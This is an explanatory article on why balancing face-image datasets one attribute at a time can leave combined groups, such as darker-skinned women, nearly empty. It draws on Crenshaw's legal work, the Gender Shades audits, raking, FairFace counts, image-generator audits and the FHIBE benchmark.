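# Balancing datasets across combinations of attributes: why one attribute at a time is not enough

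## What it means to balance a dataset on one attribute or on several

Programs that analyse pictures of people, for example to unlock a phone or estimate someone's age, rely on large collections of images called datasets. Programs learn from training data, and engineers use benchmarks to measure how well the finished programs work. Balancing a dataset means choosing its contents so that certain groups of people, or certain kinds of picture, appear in equal numbers. The usual aim is to keep the program from working well for the groups that dominate the dataset and badly for everyone else. A common method is to balance one attribute at a time, such as gender, then skin tone, then age. A dataset balanced this way can still contain almost nobody with a particular combination of those attributes.

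Suppose a company has collected 1,000 portraits and noted each sitter's gender and skin tone, with two possible values for each.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Men | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

An attribute is a property, such as gender or skin tone, that the company records for every example and that has a fixed list of values. Gender and skin tone are demographic attributes because they describe the person. Lighting, head pose and image quality are visual attributes because they describe the picture. The figures of 500 along the edges of the table are single-attribute totals, which statisticians call marginals. Each is the number of examples with a given value of one attribute, whatever their other attributes. A combined group, which writers on fairness often call an intersectional group, is the set of all examples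 that share given values on two or more attributes. Darker-skinned women are one such group. A cell is a combined group in which every attribute under study has a fixed value. This table has four cells. If the company also recorded three age bands, the table would have twelve cells, and darker-skinned women would be spread over three of them.

The table's row and column totals can be equal even when the counts in its cells are very uneven. Here the totals are equal, but only ten of the 1,000 portraits show a darker-skinned woman.

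### Balance, coverage and representativeness

People who call a dataset "balanced" may have any of three aims in mind, and the aims can conflict.

A strictly balanced dataset has equal numbers of records for each value of one attribute, or for each combination of values across several attributes, so a description of a dataset as balanced should specify which is meant. Exact equality is rare, so practitioners usually allow some slack. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes the representation rate, which is the count of the smaller group divided by that of the larger. The dataset counts as balanced if this rate reaches a chosen threshold. For example, in a dataset of 1,000 records with two gender groups and a threshold of 0.8, the smaller group needs at least 445 records, because 445 divided by 555 is just over 0.8.

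Coverage concerns how often a combination of values occurs in the dataset. The auditor picks a minimum count, τ, and calls any group with fewer examples uncovered, regardless of the size of the other groups. With τ = 100, a dataset of 100 women and 900 men covers both genders, though it fails the 0.8 test badly. Shahbazi and colleagues judge that the ratio gives the stronger guarantee and that real datasets seldom satisfy it.

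A dataset is representative when each group's share of it matches that group's share of the population the system will serve. Checking this requires population data from outside the dataset, and the result can change if the system moves to another country.

These aims conflict when the population is uneven. Shahbazi and colleagues cite census figures that put about 7% of the US population as Asian and 75% as White. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans would therefore include about 70 Asian and 750 White people, a ratio of 0.09. Collecting ten times as many people raises the Asian group to 700, which is enough for most minimum counts, but the ratio stays the same. So a representative sample of an uneven population can cover each group well if it is large enough, but it will not be balanced at any size.

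Four invented datasets of 1,000 portraits each show that a dataset can meet one aim and miss another. In this example, the population is 47% lighter-skinned women, 47% lighter-skinned men, 3% darker-skinned women and 3% darker-skinned men, and τ is 50. Dataset A is the one in the first table.

| Dataset | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women | Darker men | Equal totals for each attribute | Equal cells | Every cell covered | Shares match the population |
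|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 | yes | no | no | no |
| B | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C | 470 | 470 | 30 | 30 | gender only | no | no | yes |
| D | 400 | 350 | 100 | 150 | gender only | no | yes | no |

Which of these datasets is best depends on what its owner wants to learn. Estimating how often a product will fail in ordinary use requires groups in the same proportions as in the population, or weights that restore those proportions. Finding out whether it fails for darker-skinned women requires enough darker-skinned women, whatever their share of the dataset. Dataset D is far better than A or C for this second purpose, even though its cells are unequal in size and its proportions do not match the population's.

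Real datasets can also be balanced on one attribute but not another. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini, 2017), a master's thesis at MIT, examined Adience, a set of face photographs for testing programs that classify gender and age. Its makers aimed for rough gender parity, and 52.0% of its subjects were women, but only 13.76% had darker skin.

### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

The concern with combined groups comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw examined how courts treated Black women who sued their employers. She began with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a ruling by the United States District Court, E. D. Missouri. Five Black women had sued General Motors over its seniority system. The company hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their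 jobs when it laid off workers by seniority in a recession. The plaintiffs argued that the system carried forward the effects of the earlier discrimination.

The court was willing to consider a claim of race discrimination or a claim of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim because General Motors had hired women before 1964, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race suit against the same employer. They replied that this would defeat the purpose of their own suit. In terms of the portrait table, the court checked only that the total for women was above zero, though the cell for Black women was empty.

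The court feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The number of combined groups does multiply with each added attribute, and people who build datasets face the same problem. But this was a poor reason to overlook a group of people who had come to court with a documented history.

Crenshaw called this way of thinking the "single-axis framework" and compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person standing in the middle can be hit by a car from one road, from the other, or from several at once. Her article also discusses *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, which is even more relevant to data. The court refused to let a Black woman represent all the women at the company, so she could not use the overall figures on women and had to prove her claim with figures on Black women alone. Those numbers were so small that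 promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought the group up to its expected share, and the court would not infer discrimination from them. An auditor who estimates an error rate from ten portraits has much the same problem.

Crenshaw also argues in the article that Black women sometimes suffer discrimination as Black women, which is more than racism and sexism added together. Including Black women in a dataset does not settle whether this happens in a given case, but without them it is impossible to check. Machine-learning researchers have taken up the statistical side of the idea. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the term "intersectionality" to Crenshaw and note that most early work on fairness between groups dealt with a single dimension such as race or gender. A system can look fair when race and gender are checked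 separately and still be unfair to a group defined by both.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) grew out of the 2017 thesis and brought the question to computer vision. It tested commercial programs that classify a photographed face as "male" or "female". Buolamwini and Gebru first checked the existing benchmarks. One of them assigned each subject a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six points and is used by dermatologists. They counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures designed for geographic variety, 59.4% of subjects were lighter-skinned men. Only 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women, too few to learn much about any program's errors on that group.

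They therefore built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries' parliaments were close to gender parity, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the skin-tone range. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types. Gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance, and were binary because the commercial programs' outputs were. The benchmark was 44.6% women and 46.4% darker-skinned people, and the four combinations of gender and skin type ranged from 21.3% (darker-skinned women) to 30.3% (lighter-skinned men). It meets the 0.8 ratio on gender and on skin type separately, but not across the four combinations, where the smallest group is about 0.70 of the largest. It was still far more even than its predecessors.

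In April and May 2017 the two researchers ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the percentage of each group that the classifier got wrong. (The paper defines its error rate through the positive predictive value, but the numbers add up only when one reads them in this way.)

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
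| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker-skinned | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter-skinned | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Face++ misclassified fewer than one in a hundred darker-skinned men but more than a third of darker-skinned women. A breakdown by skin type alone averages those two figures into a 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people, which would suggest that the program struggled with dark skin in general.

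The make-up of a benchmark also affects the overall error rate. If each classifier had kept these error rates for the four groups but been tested on a benchmark with IJB-A's proportions, the overall error would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3% for Microsoft and about 5.1% instead of 12.1% for IBM. Both would still have misclassified darker-skinned women at the same rate.

One objection is that the African portraits might have been worse photographs. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, and photo quality is hard to separate from skin type in the benchmark because only 8 of its 609 Europeans were darker-skinned women and only 27 of its 661 Africans were lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this objection by looking at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and of high resolution and the parliament had both lighter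 and darker members. There, Microsoft's classifier made no errors except on darker-skinned women, of whom it misclassified 23.8%. This answers most of the objection, although the comparison includes only 91 lighter-skinned members.

The study measured errors but could not examine the vendors' training data, because the companies' documentation did not describe it. Thin coverage of darker-skinned women in that data is a plausible cause of the errors, but the study did not test this. The researchers suggested that dark skin might go together with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that the training data under-represented.

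### What the follow-up tests found

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three vendors had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, the largest improvement for any group, and their overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, a smaller firm, which the first study had not named, did much worse on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 31.37% and 22.50% of them. Their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%. The comparison suggests that public naming had an effect, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so their rates of improvement are unknown. It is also unclear how much of the three vendors' improvement came from new training data and how much from changes to the algorithms.

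In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) retested commercial classifiers on the same benchmark and found Microsoft's 95.9% accurate on darker-skinned women and Amazon's 96.7%. The researchers warned that the companies might have trained on the benchmark's portraits, which had been available for years, and this is a reason for caution about the improvement. They also trained their own classifier on 466,256 images from eight public datasets that did not include the portraits, and weighted the examples by gender to make up for unequal numbers. It was 80.4% accurate on darker-skinned women and at least 97.3% accurate on each of the other three groups. Correcting for gender alone left a gap like the one found in 2017, but they did not train a comparison classifier with the combinations of gender and skin tone balanced.

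On a separate collection of police-style photographs, all three programs were again least accurate on African-American women, at 96.3% for Microsoft, 92.9% for Amazon and 82.8% for the researchers' own. These results concern gender classification, which newspaper headlines about *Gender Shades* often confused with face recognition. Face recognition compares two images to decide whether they show the same person. Qiu and colleagues found that errors do not carry over simply from one task to the other. Photographs of two different people were less likely to be falsely matched when the gender classifier had mislabelled one of the photographs, but people whose photographs it labelled inconsistently were more likely to go unrecognised.

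## Why equal totals for each attribute can leave a combined group nearly empty

The first example had 500 women and 500 darker-skinned people among 1,000 portraits, but only ten darker-skinned women. The same totals would also allow none, 250 or 500. Single-attribute totals determine only the smallest and largest possible size of a combined group, and for most groups of interest the two are far apart.

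### What the totals rule out

Every darker-skinned woman counts towards both the total for women and the total for darker-skinned people, so the number of darker-skinned women cannot exceed the smaller of those totals.

The smallest possible size of a combined group can be found by counting the people outside it. Suppose 80% of the people in a dataset are women and 70% have darker skin. Everyone who is not a darker-skinned woman is among the 20% who are men, the 30% who have lighter skin, or both. If no man has lighter skin, these two sets make up half the dataset, and darker-skinned women make up the other half. If every man has lighter skin, the two sets together make up only 30%, and darker-skinned women make up 70%, the maximum.

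The same reasoning works for any number of attributes. Take d attributes, pick one value of each, and write p₁ to p_d for the shares of the dataset that have those values. The share p of examples that have all of them at once must satisfy

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d − (d − 1)) ≤ p ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, p_d)

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. They apply when we know how common two things are separately but not together. *Bin-CE*, a paper on medical trials, uses the two-attribute version to calculate limits on how often two outcomes, such as a stroke and a heart problem, can happen to the same patient.

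When two attributes are each split 50/50, the lower limit on a combined group's share of the dataset is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the upper limit is 50%. Adding more evenly split attributes does not narrow this range. With ten attributes, a combined group can still hold anything from none to half of the dataset, although its equal share would be only about 0.1%.

The lower limit rises above zero only when the shares add up to more than d − 1, which takes large majorities. If two of the values each cover half the dataset or less, the limit is zero, however common the other values are. Auditors worry most about groups defined by two minority values, and the totals do not guarantee even one example of those groups.

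Statisticians use this freedom when they simulate data. *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach*, a paper on simulating test answers, describes a way to draw a random table with given row and column totals. The computer picks a value between the two limits for one cell, then fills in the other cells one by one to match the totals. In a table with two rows and two columns, the first pick determines the other three cells. If the totals are all 500 and the pick for darker-skinned women is 10, the other cells have to be 490, 490 and 10.

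The totals of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark are likewise compatible with any share of darker-skinned women from 0 to 44.6%. The actual share was 21.3% because of the countries Buolamwini and Gebru chose, and other countries could have given the same totals with far fewer darker-skinned women.

### Balancing one attribute after another

People often correct a lopsided dataset one attribute at a time. They make the gender totals equal, then the skin-tone totals, and because the second correction upsets the first, they repeat both until all the totals are equal. Survey statisticians call this raking. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed it in 1940 for adjusting census tables, and it is still a standard way of weighting surveys. The corrections are usually weights, so an example with a weight of 2 counts as two examples.

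Suppose 1,000 portraits start out as in the first row of this table, and the target is 500 for each gender and 500 for each skin tone. Each round corrects gender, then skin tone. The figures are weighted counts, rounded to whole numbers.

| | Lighter women | Darker women | Lighter men | Darker men | All women | All darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 50 | 250 | 300 | 450 | 350 |
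| Round 1, after gender | 444 | 56 | 227 | 273 | 500 | 328 |
| Round 1, after skin tone | 331 | 85 | 169 | 415 | 415 | 500 |
| End of round 2 | 367 | 111 | 133 | 389 | 478 | 500 |
| End of round 3 | 375 | 119 | 125 | 381 | 494 | 500 |
| Where it settles | 378 | 122 | 122 | 378 | 500 | 500 |

The first correction multiplies the weight of every woman by 500/450 and of every man by 500/550. The second multiplies the weight of every darker-skinned person by about 1.52 and of every lighter-skinned person by about 0.74. After a few rounds, the totals for women and men are nearly equal, as are the totals for darker- and lighter-skinned people. But the total for darker-skinned women levels off at about 122, less than half of the 250 it would be if all four groups were equal.

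Raking can leave a combined group nearly empty because it cannot change the odds ratio between the two attributes. The dataset starts with 8 lighter-skinned women for every darker-skinned woman (400/50) and 0.83 lighter-skinned men for every darker-skinned man (250/300). The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or 9.6. Multiplying the counts of all women by one number doesn't change the ratio among women. Multiplying the counts of all lighter-skinned people by one number changes the ratios among women and men by the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The odds ratio is therefore still 9.6 after raking.

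That is enough to find the final table without doing the rounds. If both sets of totals are 500 and there are x darker-skinned women, there must also be x lighter-skinned men and 500 − x people in each of the other two cells. The odds ratio is then ((500 − x)/x)² = 9.6, so (500 − x)/x is about 3.1 and x is about 122. More generally, raking two attributes to 50/50 leaves each of the two smaller cells with a share of 0.5/(1 + √r), where r is the odds ratio, or its inverse if r is below 1. That share is 25% only if r = 1, meaning gender and skin tone were unrelated to begin with. In the first table, with cells of 490 and 10, the odds ratio is 2,401 and the formula gives 1%. Raking would not change that dataset, because its totals are already equal.

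In this example, raking cut the number of portraits of lighter-skinned men from 250 to 122, even though 250 was exactly the number needed for equal cells.

This behavior suits raking's original purpose. Of all the tables with the required totals, raking finds the one closest to the starting table, in a precise statistical sense, and it preserves the association between the attributes. That is what a pollster wants when they know the population's totals and trust the sample on everything else. Someone who wants equal cells, however, needs to remove that association. Collecting new images can also preserve it. If a collector gets more women from the source that supplied the first 450, about eight in nine of them will again have lighter skin.

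Raking cannot fill a cell that starts empty, because multiplying zero by any weight gives zero. If the example had no darker-skinned women, all 500 women would have to be lighter-skinned, which would meet the total for lighter skin and leave no room for lighter-skinned men. Raking would therefore push the weighted count of lighter-skinned men slowly towards zero, from 250 to about 24 after ten rounds and 2.5 after a hundred. The weighted dataset would approach one with only 500 lighter-skinned women and 500 darker-skinned men, even though the totals for gender and skin tone would be equal. With three or more attributes, it is also possible to rake on pairs of attributes, but a dataset may contain every pair of values and still lack some of the triples.

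### Small shares, linked attributes and missing sources

A combined group can be small simply because each attribute value that defines it is rare, even if nobody left that group out in particular. When attributes are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others, a combined group's share of the dataset is the product of the shares of its individual values. For example, if three independent values each cover 10% of a dataset, 0.1% of the examples have all three, or 100 in 100,000.

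Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, study how to learn from data in which some groups' successful cases are missing, as when a college's old admissions rules kept out applicants who would have done well. With k groups that can overlap, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations of membership (1,024 for ten groups), and estimating how often cases go missing in each would take far too much data. By assuming that group memberships are independent, they need only one rate per group. They defend the assumption for sex and race on the ground that knowing a person's sex does not in itself reveal their race, though they also call it an empirical question. The assumption is roughly true of populations but sometimes false in datasets that people have collected.

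*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) describes a dataset where combined groups seem to be small mostly because some attribute values are rare. Harvard-FairVLMed is a medical dataset that records patients' race, gender, ethnicity and language. These attributes look broadly independent in the paper's charts, with a similar split between men and women in each race group, for instance. Ethnicity and language are probably an exception, since Spanish speakers are much more likely than others to be Hispanic. Non-Hispanic English speakers make up 94.8% of the records, and white non-Hispanic English speakers alone make up 74.5%. Every combination that involves a Hispanic patient or a speaker of another language falls within the remaining 5.2%, and dividing those records by race and gender makes the groups smaller still.

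In other datasets the attributes are clearly linked. *SensitiveLoss* (2020), a paper on making face recognition fairer, describes RFW, a benchmark with about 10,000 images of 3,000 people in each of four groups, which its makers label Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African. The groups are equal in size, but women are about 35% of the first three and less than 10% of the African group. Women are at most 29% of the whole benchmark, and would be about the same share of the African group if gender and race were independent. An auditor who checked each attribute separately would find four equal racial groups and too few women, but would not learn that African women were the scarcest.

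The same paper describes two other collections. BUPT-Balancedface has 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities, with about 7,000 people in each of the same four groups, but it has no gender labels, so nobody can tell from its records whether it has the same gap. DiveFace has 4,000 people in each of six combinations of gender and a three-way ethnic category, so combinations can be equal in size when a dataset's makers set a target for each one. However, six combinations is a small number, and one of the three ethnic categories puts people from sub-Saharan Africa and India together.

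Some groups are thin or absent because the source contained few or none of their members. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) set out to build a face dataset with a better racial balance than earlier ones, starting from the US Census Bureau's race categories. They found very few Native Americans or Hawaiian and Pacific Islanders in their photographs, which came mostly from Flickr, and dropped both categories. Tables of FairFace's counts don't show this gap because they have no rows for the missing groups. Similarly, General Motors' hiring records from before 1964 included no Black women, so no reweighting could have shown how the company treated them.

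If the attributes were independent, the expected count for a combined group would be the product of each attribute's share and the size of the dataset. If this expected count is small, the totals are enough to explain why the group is small. If the real count is well below it, the attributes are linked. If the real count is zero, the auditor cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the source contained few such people or none, and has to ask how the collectors found their images.

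### FairFace's 126 groups

FairFace gives every image a race (seven categories), an age band (nine) and a gender (two), which makes 126 combined groups. Its full title includes "balanced race, gender, and age", but its sampling was adjusted only for race, with no step to even out age, or gender within each race. FairFace first estimated the racial make-up of each country's pictures by labelling 7,125 faces drawn at random from a large public collection of Flickr photographs. It then changed how many images it took from each country so that White faces would not dominate, and stopped taking any from the United States and Europe once it had enough.

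Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, counted the 86,744 training images by group before discarding some from the larger groups for their experiments. The smallest group, Middle Eastern women over 70, has 22 images, and the largest, White women aged 20 to 29, has 2,972. If all 126 groups were equal, each would have about 688.

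FairFace's age totals are far from balanced, with 842 people over 70 and 25,598 aged 20 to 29, so the 22 does not prove that balanced totals can hide an almost empty group. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) lists the training images by race and gender, and these figures make it possible to work out, step by step, how much of the shortage the age totals explain.

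| What the calculation takes into account | Middle Eastern women over 70 |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all 126 groups equal | 688 |
| The real number of people over 70 | 60 |
| Also the real number of Middle Eastern people | 45 |
| Also the real number of women | 42 |
| Also the real number of Middle Eastern women | 28 |
| Actual count | 22 |

Most of the shortage comes from age alone. The dataset has only 842 people over 70, so even a perfectly equal split across the 14 combinations of race and gender would leave about 60 in each. The actual totals for race and gender lower the expected count for this group to 42, which is 842 × (9,216/86,744) × (40,758/86,744). An auditor using only the single-attribute totals would have predicted a very small group.

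The next step, from 42 to 28, does come from linked attributes. Only 2,847 of the 9,216 Middle Eastern faces, or 31%, are women, while women make up between 47% and 50% of each of the other six race categories. If gender and race were independent, there would be about 4,330 Middle Eastern women. The totals for gender and race don't show this shortfall, since women are 47% of the whole dataset and Middle Eastern faces are 11%. Krishnan and colleagues describe this training set as balanced on gender and race. It is not known why the Middle Eastern images are so heavily male. Perhaps the photographs that people from these countries posted on Flickr showed fewer women.

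The last step, from 28 to 22, could be chance. A count that averages 28 will often land about five above or below that. The labels also add some uncertainty, because three paid workers judged each person's age, race and gender from the picture, and the dataset uses the labels that at least two of them agreed on.

The largest group, White women in their twenties, is larger than it would be if the attributes were independent. The single-attribute totals would already make it large, at about 2,290 people, but the dataset has 2,972. That is about 30% more, because White women were more likely than other people in the dataset to be in their twenties.

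Collecting more images by the same method would help only slowly. At the present rate, FairFace's training set would need some 394,000 images before it contained 100 Middle Eastern women over 70. Kärkkäinen and Joo quote an earlier paper's view that it is "infeasible to balance across all possible co-occurrences" of attributes in pictures taken outside a laboratory. This is a good reason not to expect 126 equal groups, but a weaker excuse for the Middle Eastern gender gap, which involves only 14 combinations of race and gender and would have shown up in a simple two-way table.

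### Eight image generators

Models that generate pictures from written descriptions now produce many of the faces people see online, and their output sometimes becomes training data for other models. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) examined eight open models, four Western and four Chinese, released between 2023 and 2025. They asked each model for 1,000 photorealistic portraits of a person, with no mention of age, gender or race. The study did not cover closed systems such as DALL-E 3 or Midjourney.

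The researchers labeled the faces with a classifier trained on FairFace. It identified gender correctly in 99.2% of generated test images whose intended attributes were known, and race in 87.9%. They sorted the faces into 24 groups by gender, race (White, Black, Asian, and Others, which covered Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces) and age (under 40, 40 to 59, and 60 or over). They called a group near zero if fewer than ten of a model's 1,000 faces belonged to it.

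On average, 16.5 of each model's 24 groups were nearly empty, ranging from 11 for Flux to 20 for Proteus and SANA. Seven of the eight rarest groups were of people aged 60 or over, and none of the 8,000 faces was an older Black woman. For some models, the upper limit on a group's share explains most of this. All of SANA's faces were under 40, so its 16 middle-aged and older groups had to be empty. It also produced no Black faces, which emptied another two groups. An audit of one attribute at a time would have caught both problems.

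Wei and colleagues pay special attention to Black women under 40 because many of these models often generate young people and women. The table below shows their figures as percentages of each model's 1,000 faces. The expected share is the product of the three columns before it. The largest possible share, which is not in their paper, is the smallest of those three.

| Model | Under 40 | Women | Black | Largest possible | Expected | Observed |
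|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 78.5 | 36.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.49 | 1.9 |
| Proteus | 91.6 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97.4 | 17.2 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 2.33 | 0.6 |
| SANA | 100.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Hunyuan | 94.9 | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | 82.1 | 12.7 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 2.10 | 1.7 |
| Kolors | 93.0 | 46.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Wan2.1 | 98.1 | 47.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 9.26 | 6.4 |

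In Proteus, SANA, Hunyuan and Kolors, the cause is that the models almost never generate Black faces of any kind. Together they produced 13 Black faces in 4,000 images.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the clearest case of linked attributes. If its attributes were independent, its totals would imply 23 young Black women in 1,000 images. It produced six, too large a gap to be chance. The supplementary tables show no older Black women, so those six were the only women among its 139 Black faces. Women made up 4% of its Black faces, compared with 17% of its output overall.

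Wei and colleagues group Flux and Qwen with Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the evidence for these two models is weaker. Flux produced 19 young Black women, compared with 25 expected from its totals, and Qwen produced 17, compared with 21 expected. Gaps of that size could easily be chance. The case against Flux is stronger when age is left out, because only 20 of its 88 Black faces were women, compared with about 32 expected from its overall share of women. Qwen's gap could still be due to chance.

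An audit of single attributes would flag Flux, although they write that it would not flag the model's 36% women and 8.8% Black faces. They estimate that Black people make up 16.9% of the world's population, about twice the share in Flux's output, and in their own test of race alone, that output differs from the world's population by far more than chance would explain. The audit would miss that women are scarcer among Flux's Black faces than among its other faces.

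Wan2.1 produced by far the most young Black women of the eight models. The researchers compare every model with a world baseline of 5.27%, and Wan2.1 is the only one above it, at 6.4%, although they say in one sentence that no model reaches the baseline. They take Wan2.1 as evidence that combined groups come out much better when a model's race and gender totals are close to the world's. But Wan2.1's own totals predict 93 young Black women and it produced 64, a gap too large for chance. Measured against its own totals, it has the same fault as Stable Diffusion 3.5 in a milder form.

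No worldwide figures exist for age, gender and race together, so Wei and colleagues multiplied the world shares of people under 40 (62.7%), women (49.7%) and Black people (16.9%) to get a baseline of 5.27%. This assumes that the three attributes are independent, but the researchers count the population of sub-Saharan Africa as Black, and that population is much younger than the world's. The true figure is therefore almost certainly above 5.27%, though it can't exceed about 8.4%, the share of Black women of all ages. Wan2.1's 6.4% may fall short of it.

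Pooling images from several sources can also create a shortage that no single source has. A dataset of all 8,000 portraits would be 42% women, 8% Black and 92% under 40, and multiplying those totals predicts about 250 young Black women. Doing the same calculation for each model and adding the results gives only 164, because SANA and Hunyuan supplied more than half of the women and almost no Black faces, while Qwen and Stable Diffusion 3.5 supplied more than half of the Black faces and few women. The actual number is 106, since gender and race are also linked within some models' images. Merging a mostly female collection with a mostly Black one to even out the totals would cause the same problem.

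Visual attributes can also be linked to demographic ones. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with six emotion words, asking for a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person. With the neutral request, this made seven sets of 8,000 faces, balanced by expression. Among the neutral faces, 80.3% were aged 20 to 39 and 7.5% were 40 to 59, compared with 40.4% and 53.8% of the angry faces. The neutral set therefore had about 600 middle-aged faces and the angry set about 4,300. A program that learned to recognise anger from these pictures could do fairly well by looking for signs of middle age.

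## Choosing which attributes, categories and combinations to check

Counting can reveal gaps only in the attributes and categories that someone has recorded. The company with 1,000 portraits recorded gender and skin tone, so its table shows that darker-skinned women are scarce. The company did not record lighting, so the table would not show whether all ten of those women's portraits had been taken in a dim room. Before counting, an auditor has to decide which attributes to include, how finely to divide each one, which combinations to leave out and where to get the labels.

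### Why lighting and head pose belong on the list

Most audits of face data start with gender, age, and race or skin tone, because earlier audits found errors there. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, argue that these attributes are not enough for testing face recognition. A face recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Bad lighting, a turned head or a blurred picture can change the score for anyone, so a group with worse photographs will seem harder to recognise.

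The face datasets BFW (800 people in eight groups), DemogPairs (600 people in six groups) and BUPT-Balancedface balance the number of people in each demographic group, but their makers did not control head pose or image quality. In all three, facial brightness ranged from under 10 to over 220 on a scale that ends at 255. These ranges cover each dataset as a whole, so they do not show whether one group's photographs were darker than another's.

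Wu and Bowyer also tested whether equal numbers matter. They sampled each of eight race and gender groups three times, taking 200 people with 15 photographs each, then 100 people with 20, then 50 people with 25. The similarity scores had nearly the same distribution each time. Equal numbers of people therefore do little to make a test of one-to-one matching fair, although numbers do affect the results when a program searches for one face among many.

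Their own test set, BA-test, has groups of very unequal size but similar picture conditions. They started with roughly three million images from the public VGGFace2 collection and kept only sharp, evenly lit ones with the head turned no more than 20 degrees in any direction. That left 177,227 images of 8,321 people, from 188 Black women to 3,631 White men. They also dropped everyone aged 50 or over, because the collection had so few older people in some groups.

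BFW comes from the same collection, which allows a comparison. The table shows how often a program mistook two different people for the same person, as a multiple of the rate for White men in the same test set. The middle row is for a random sample of VGGFace2 with as many people and images as BA-test.

| Test set | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | Indian women | Indian men | White women |
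|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW (equal numbers) | 53 | 23 | 36 | 16 | 33 | 32 | 8 |
| Random sample | 27 | 14 | 31 | 6 | 27 | 17 | 2.6 |
| BA-test (similar conditions) | 16 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 14 | 2.4 |

The figure for Asian women fell from 27 in the random sample to 16 in BA-test, while the figure for Black women hardly changed. Picture conditions seem to explain a good part of the gap for Asian women and almost none of the gap for Black women. The comparison is imperfect because Wu and Bowyer also removed photographs filed under the wrong person's name, and those cause false matches too.

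No list of visual attributes is complete. When the two researchers then matched men and women on how much of the face was visible, the gender gap in scores for pairs of the same person shrank by 24% on average, but the gap for pairs of different people grew among Indian and White faces.

### Recording person, camera and surroundings together

Wu and Bowyer lost more than nine-tenths of their images by controlling the conditions. The alternative is to keep varied pictures, record the conditions of each, and account for them in the analysis. Sony AI did this for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues introduced in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (*Nature*, November 2025).

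FHIBE has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, taken with 785 camera models. Each image has records of the person's age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and of the lighting (six categories), weather (seven), type of scene (sixteen), body pose (sixteen), camera position and camera distance. The images fall into 1,234 combinations of age band, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The largest combination has 1,129 images, the smallest has one, and the median is nine.

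Every person in the pictures signed a consent form, which Sony designed to meet European data protection law. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony handles withdrawal requests within 30 days and tells users to delete the old version of the dataset, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Users may not try to identify anyone or train AI systems on the images, except to develop ways of detecting or reducing bias.

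Sony asked its suppliers for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups combining age, pronouns and ancestry, but did not get them. The data is about evenly balanced by pronouns, but younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry are over-represented, and older people are scarce. Setting a target for every combination is better than setting none, but it doesn't guarantee enough participants in each group.

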